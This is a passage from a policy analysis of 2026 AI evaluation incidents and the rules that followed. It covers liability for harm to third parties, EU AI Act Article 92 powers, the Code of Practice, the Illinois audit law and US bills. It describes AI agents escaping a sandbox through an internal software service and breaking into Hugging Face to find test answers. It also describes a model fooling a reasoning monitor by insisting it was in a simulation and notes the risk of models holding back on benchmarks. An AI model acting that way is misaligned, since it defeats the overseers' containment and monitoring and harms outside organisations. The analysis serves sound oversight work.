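OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had blocked its test machines from the internet but let them get software through an internal service. AI agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to their test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

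An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI had software for monitoring models' reasoning but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July.

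OpenAI's test also included tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. This supports AISI's suspicion that models take greater risks when they cannot find a legitimate solution.

AISI could have made its test safer by supplying tools through a restricted service rather than the open internet. Someone would still need to watch what passes through that service, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one of the same kind in the intrusion.

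There are too few incidents to tell whether outside or in-house testing is more dangerous. OpenAI has more money for security than most evaluators, but a model that escapes inside OpenAI is closer to the company's weights and internal systems. AISI's agents did not try to attack AISI's own systems.

### What changed afterwards

AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and its staff must now justify internet access each time. It is also checking that models can solve each task in the intended way. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reported. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident.

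Irregular switched off the affected test, expanded its manual checks and created a team to challenge its assumptions about security. It intends to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching web address since the last one. It has also promised a white paper on testing models safely. OpenAI said it would review its process for approving internet access and lowered safeguards for outside tests, as well as when evaluators should stop a test.

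Anthropic made the most specific demands. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and later resumed them with new rules, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these rules, evaluators should keep models off the internet by default and confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than say the model has no access, since that may turn out to be false.

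The rules also call for a monitor that watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model goes beyond the test's scope. Watching the reasoning alone may not be enough. When Anthropic tested a monitor of that kind on Mythos 5's attack, the monitor found nothing wrong because the model repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic says it follows the same rules in its own tests. This parity is useful because needlessly strict rules would slow Anthropic's own work too. But an evaluator that wants internet access for a realistic test of an unreleased model now has to work out with Anthropic whether this can be done safely, which gives Anthropic another way to narrow what outsiders test.

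Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents at Irregular. METR can see transcripts from before and after the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

### Who would answer to an injured stranger

Suppose the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code, and a small business that installed it had lost its customer records. The business would have no contract with AISI or Anthropic. Its most likely claim would be negligence, according to lawyers in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The business would have to show that AISI or Anthropic had failed to take reasonable precautions against harm they could have foreseen.

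The business would have a fairly strong claim against AISI, because AISI opened the connection, did not watch the test live, and began the test four days after OpenAI's warning. The business could also argue that Anthropic had supplied the model without its filters and had already seen milder reckless behaviour in its models. AISI and Anthropic would probably blame each other.

The earliest attacks in Irregular's tests came months before OpenAI's warning, so Irregular could more easily argue that nobody expected a model to behave that way. But checking that a network is really sealed was a basic precaution long before 2026.

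Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it was careful, would help victims more. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law. But a new California law, described in Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), generally prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability just because the system acted autonomously.

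The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets victims sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could be liable for recklessness if it disabled a model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. But the provision they cite covers reckless damage only by someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", and Irregular's staff did not intend to enter anyone's computer. Cohen and colleagues point to the author of an early self-spreading program, but he had released it onto a network deliberately.

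British law may leave a similar gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorised access, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The law firm asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to release such a system recklessly or negligently.

All these claims depend on the victim finding out who did it. Two of the organisations attacked in Irregular's tests did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. A duty to notify victims promptly might therefore help them more than a new right to sue.

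### Contracts, insurance and government immunity

A contract between a developer and an evaluator can settle which of them eventually pays for harm caused by a test, but it cannot limit claims by third parties who never signed it. Evaluators are more exposed in this respect than CrowdStrike, whose contract with Delta capped its liability. Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of a website's terms may be the easiest claim to bring. GitHub, which hosted the project that Mythos 5 targeted, confirmed that the agents had violated its terms. But that claim would belong to GitHub, so the project's maintainer would need a different one.

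A small nonprofit could not cover the costs of a serious intrusion. A developer could promise to cover the nonprofit's losses, which would be fair if the developer had supplied a model without filters. The nonprofit would then depend on the developer's money if something went wrong, but the promise would harm its independence less if the developer could not withdraw it after a critical report.

Insurance would reduce that dependence, but insurers commonly exclude deliberate or criminal acts. They might also argue that an evaluator knowingly took the risk by running a hacking model without filters. Evaluators should therefore tell their insurers exactly how they run such tests and get written confirmation of what the policy covers.

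AISI is part of the British government, which people can sue in British courts for its employees' negligence under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. An American victim would find it much harder to sue AISI in American courts, because American law generally protects foreign governments from lawsuits. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American accused Ethiopia of putting spyware on his computer in Maryland, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. A claim over a test that AISI ran in Britain could fail for the same reason, but Irregular has no such immunity.

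### What a safe harbour would cover

In 2024, 23 AI experts called for a legal safe harbour and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. A legal safe harbour protects people from liability if they follow certain rules. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that the experts were worried about how computer-crime law applied to testing systems such as ChatGPT. The experts wanted AI companies to promise not to sue such testers or suspend their accounts.

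This would help an independent researcher who breaks a company's terms of use by tricking its chatbot into giving dangerous advice. It would not have helped AISI or Irregular much, because they already had permission to test the models. A promise by OpenAI not to sue a tester would not waive the rights of a website owner whose database the tester's model has entered. The liability waivers that Hurel and colleagues recommend have the same limit.

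The US Justice Department already offers some protection. Since 2022 it has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. But the policy is meant for people who look for flaws so that someone can fix them, whereas the models in these tests broke into strangers' systems to complete an exercise. The policy also does not stop victims from suing.

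Lawmakers could write a safe harbour that covers harm to strangers. If it blocked claims for compensation, people who never agreed to the test would bear the losses. A better version would protect careful evaluators from prosecution and let victims recover their losses from the evaluator, the developer or an insurer. To qualify, an evaluator might have to seal the test environment, monitor the test live and promptly notify anyone affected.

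Anthropic's new rules would be a good starting point for those conditions. But a developer allowed to set the conditions for tests of its own models could leave a critical evaluator unprotected by writing rules the evaluator could not meet.

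## Laws and bills that would require access for AI evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all tested models in 2026 with the developers' agreement. Governments have begun to require such access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to AI models and fine companies that refuse. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and members of Congress have proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies.

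### What the European Commission can demand

The relevant parts of the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. The Act's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires companies to keep, along with any other information it needs to check their compliance.

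Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, test the model itself. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can do this if a company's documents are not enough to tell whether it is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. "Systemic risks" is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. The Commission can ask for access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

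That wording left room for argument over weights and internal systems. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled much of this with detailed rules. The Commission may ask for the weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access that employees have, if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it. It may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. That probably includes activations, so an expert could repeat Anthropic's steering experiments, which require white-box access (AL3). A company that objected to handing over its weights might argue in court that these rules go beyond the Act.

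The company cannot impose restrictions that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so the company cannot comply by supplying an interface too slow to use.

The Commission can make the company switch off logs that record what the evaluators do, which protects the test questions. But security teams also rely on such logs to notice an intruder using an evaluator's password, so the Commission would need to keep good records of its own.

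The Commission chooses the experts under Article 92. It can invite applications and keep a standing list, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or hire through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. This complicates choosing METR or Apollo Research, which are among the most experienced evaluators, because both have had recent agreements with AI companies. The rules do not automatically disqualify them, but the Commission would have to explain why it trusted them. The independence test covers ties to AI companies but not ties to governments, which were the problem with Kaspersky.

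A company can object to an expert, but only the Commission can dismiss one. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each member of Transluce's team.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can do so for refusing access, without first having to prove that the model is dangerous. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. These remedies are better suited to a model that the company sells than to one that it uses only internally.

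### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. OpenAI offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic was slower to open Claude Mythos to EU institutions. A Commission spokesman said in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

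The powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

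In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, monitoring and "external evaluation". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's attacks on three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

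All of these were requests for information. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct an Article 92 evaluation, but it does not appear to have announced one by early December. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, while the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally. But a company that sells some models in Europe must also manage the risks of developing them, so the Commission has a reasonable case for asking.

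Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's safety code had recommended 100 for the safety unit and 200 in total. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so the AI Office would probably need outside experts to examine several companies at once. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among "the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI, but the office has barely begun to use the strongest ones.

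The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A worried employee could use it instead of telling a private evaluator. But the safety code's drafters warned that existing law did not fully protect AI whistleblowers.

### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

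Article 92 is for occasional investigations by the Commission. For routine outside testing, the EU relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

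Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before its release. The risks always include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the same standard of access for the company's own testers and outside evaluators. Both should get "adequate" access, which can include activations, the raw chain of thought, next-word probabilities and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power.

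The Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Following it would give much more time to evaluators who have had to finish in less than a week, as some did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The words "as appropriate" make the list of access much weaker. A company could decide that a test does not need activations, and an outsider who has not seen them would have trouble disputing that. But the company must tell the AI Office what access it gave its own testers and outsiders. The office can compare the two, which gives this parity rule an outside check that the 2009 undertaking on Windows lacked.

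Companies can skip outside testing in two situations. One is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The company must show that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks and has no known differences that would make it more dangerous. A company's most capable new model should rarely qualify, but the company runs the benchmarks, so a model that holds back during tests could qualify when it shouldn't.

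The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. There are few good evaluators, so some companies will search in good faith and find none. But the exception also gives companies a reason to offer terms that no careful evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask what terms they offered.

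The Code also covers testing after release, when signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale, its raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. A company cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that 23 experts requested in 2024, but they do not cover claims by third parties. The company still selects the evaluators, but must publish its criteria.

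Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If the company concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk. The Code leaves that judgment to the company, so a worrying outside report does not stop a release unless the company agrees with it or the Commission intervenes.

### Who decides whether an evaluator is good enough

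The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires outside evaluators to have relevant expertise, security measures and no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. At first, each company decided whether an evaluator qualified. The AI Office now plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

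In July 2026 the office presented its plan to experts from 19 organisations, chosen partly for their experience of testing models. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. They knew the subject well, but some may have been helping to write the rules that the office will use to judge them and their future competitors.

The AI Office is also considering terms for embedded evaluators and will hold a workshop on them in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access these evaluators need, who should grade them, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report. It also asks whether reports should indicate what the company removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic. The office could turn the best terms from the 2026 pilots into a standard, but it has not yet proposed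 any terms.

### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The audits start in 2028.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must be competent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

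The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, without redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These conditions limit leaks but could make it hard to check a long technical document against other evidence.

The audit's main weakness is that it may not test whether a company's model is dangerous. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act and of the company's internal controls. The Act requires the company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so an auditor could confirm that the company followed its plan even if the plan is poor. The audit might still catch a company that launched a model without running a promised safety test.

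The public and the state get a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full version, although the company must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The gap is strange because officials cannot judge a redaction without seeing the text it covers. The Illinois Attorney General could perhaps get the full report in a lawsuit, but would have to suspect a violation first.

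The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the threat of an unfavorable published report may be a stronger deterrent.

| | AI Act, Article 92 | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The Commission | The company | The company |
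| Who vets it | The Commission; the company may object | The company; the AI Office plans to score evaluators | The company, under conditions set by the Act |
| How deep it may look | Up to weights and employee-level access | "Adequate" access, which can include activations | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance |
| Who sees the result | The Commission | The company and, subject to confidentiality, the AI Office | The company; the state and the public see a redacted version |
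| What can follow | Fines, restrictions or recall | The company reconsiders the release; the Commission may step in | Civil penalties if the company broke the Act |

### Proposals in Congress and voluntary reviews

No federal law requires frontier AI companies to give evaluators access. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

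The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and this proposal comes closest to that model. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would help victims of an attack like those in the July tests. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

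Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give evaluators' findings more influence, because a company could not release the model while officials were still considering them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a model under that bill, but it might have to argue in each case about how much danger is too much.

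Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators usually find evidence of dangerous abilities or unreliable safeguards, which may fall well short of proving an imminent catastrophe, so a regulator could have an alarming report and be unable to act on it. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

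DLA Piper also mentions independent audits in connection with the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two federal legislators.

For now the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Companies have also made pledges under a White House accord, and OpenAI cited one of them for its November pilots. If an evaluator in those pilots reports a serious problem, the publicity may embarrass OpenAI, but the pilot agreements don't give any outside authority the power to require changes.

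### How compulsory access has worked on social media

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, already gives some outside researchers a legal right to internal data from large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of the act covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want the data to study systemic risks apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data safe. They must also agree to publish their results free of charge.

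The regulator then sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. Expecting criticism is therefore not a valid reason for a platform to reject researchers.

The system started slowly. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the Commission's detailed rules on internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Early enforcement concerned public data, which should have been much easier to share. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing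 researchers' access to public data.

For the AI Act, the Commission avoided the long delay by adopting the rules for Article 92 evaluations before its powers began. But the Act has no equivalent of the researcher's application. The Commission decides what to investigate under Article 92, and outside evaluators apply to the company under the Code of Practice, so a university team with an idea for a test has no regulator that can order a developer to give it access.

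### Whether a mandate would improve on voluntary access

Supporters of a mandate argue that a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it becomes inconvenient. The open letter to EU leaders adds that companies largely report on their own compliance, so the EU needs the means to verify their claims about matters such as computing power. Anthropic's withdrawal of METR's planned check on computing power supports both points.

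Companies can reply that they already give some evaluators more access than most laws would require. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied its internal data, while an Illinois auditor could meet the law's requirements largely by reading documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" the work of internal teams, who know their systems better. This is sensible but hardly an argument against a mandate, because none of these laws would replace internal teams, and a mandate would matter most for companies that now give outside evaluators no access.

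A legal minimum could also become the most that companies offer. Ajeya Cotra has warned that AI safety has no settled methods to audit against. That warning applies to Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and may check whatever is easy to document. The Code of Practice partly avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" testing, so companies' duties should grow as methods improve. Its lead drafters also wanted a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AI can change a lot in two years, so regulators will need to update their guidance between reviews.

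Security is a harder problem. An AI company can now refuse an evaluator whose computers it does not trust, but under Article 92 it can only object. Even careful evaluators can make mistakes, as METR's two security incidents in 2026 showed. The Commission must consider experts' security before appointing them and can dismiss them if they become careless, but dismissing them will not recover stolen weights. It could avoid much of the danger by requesting weights only when access through an interface or a secure enclave on the company's premises would not be enough.

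The opposite complaint is that strict vetting would leave a few approved evaluators with most of the work. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI researchers often lack auditing experience. A few approved firms could become expensive, overworked and friendly with the companies they audit every year. Without any vetting, though, a company could hire an evaluator that knows little or asks few questions.

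The AI Office has raised the possibility of requiring individual embedded evaluators to rotate between assignments and of giving evaluators credit for work they cannot publish. Rotation would make it harder for an evaluator to grow too close to one company. Credit for confidential work would mostly help established evaluators, since newcomers have done little of it. Newcomers would benefit more if the office let them qualify for one kind of test at a time. A small team that knows biology well, for example, would not also have to prove that it could audit a whole company.
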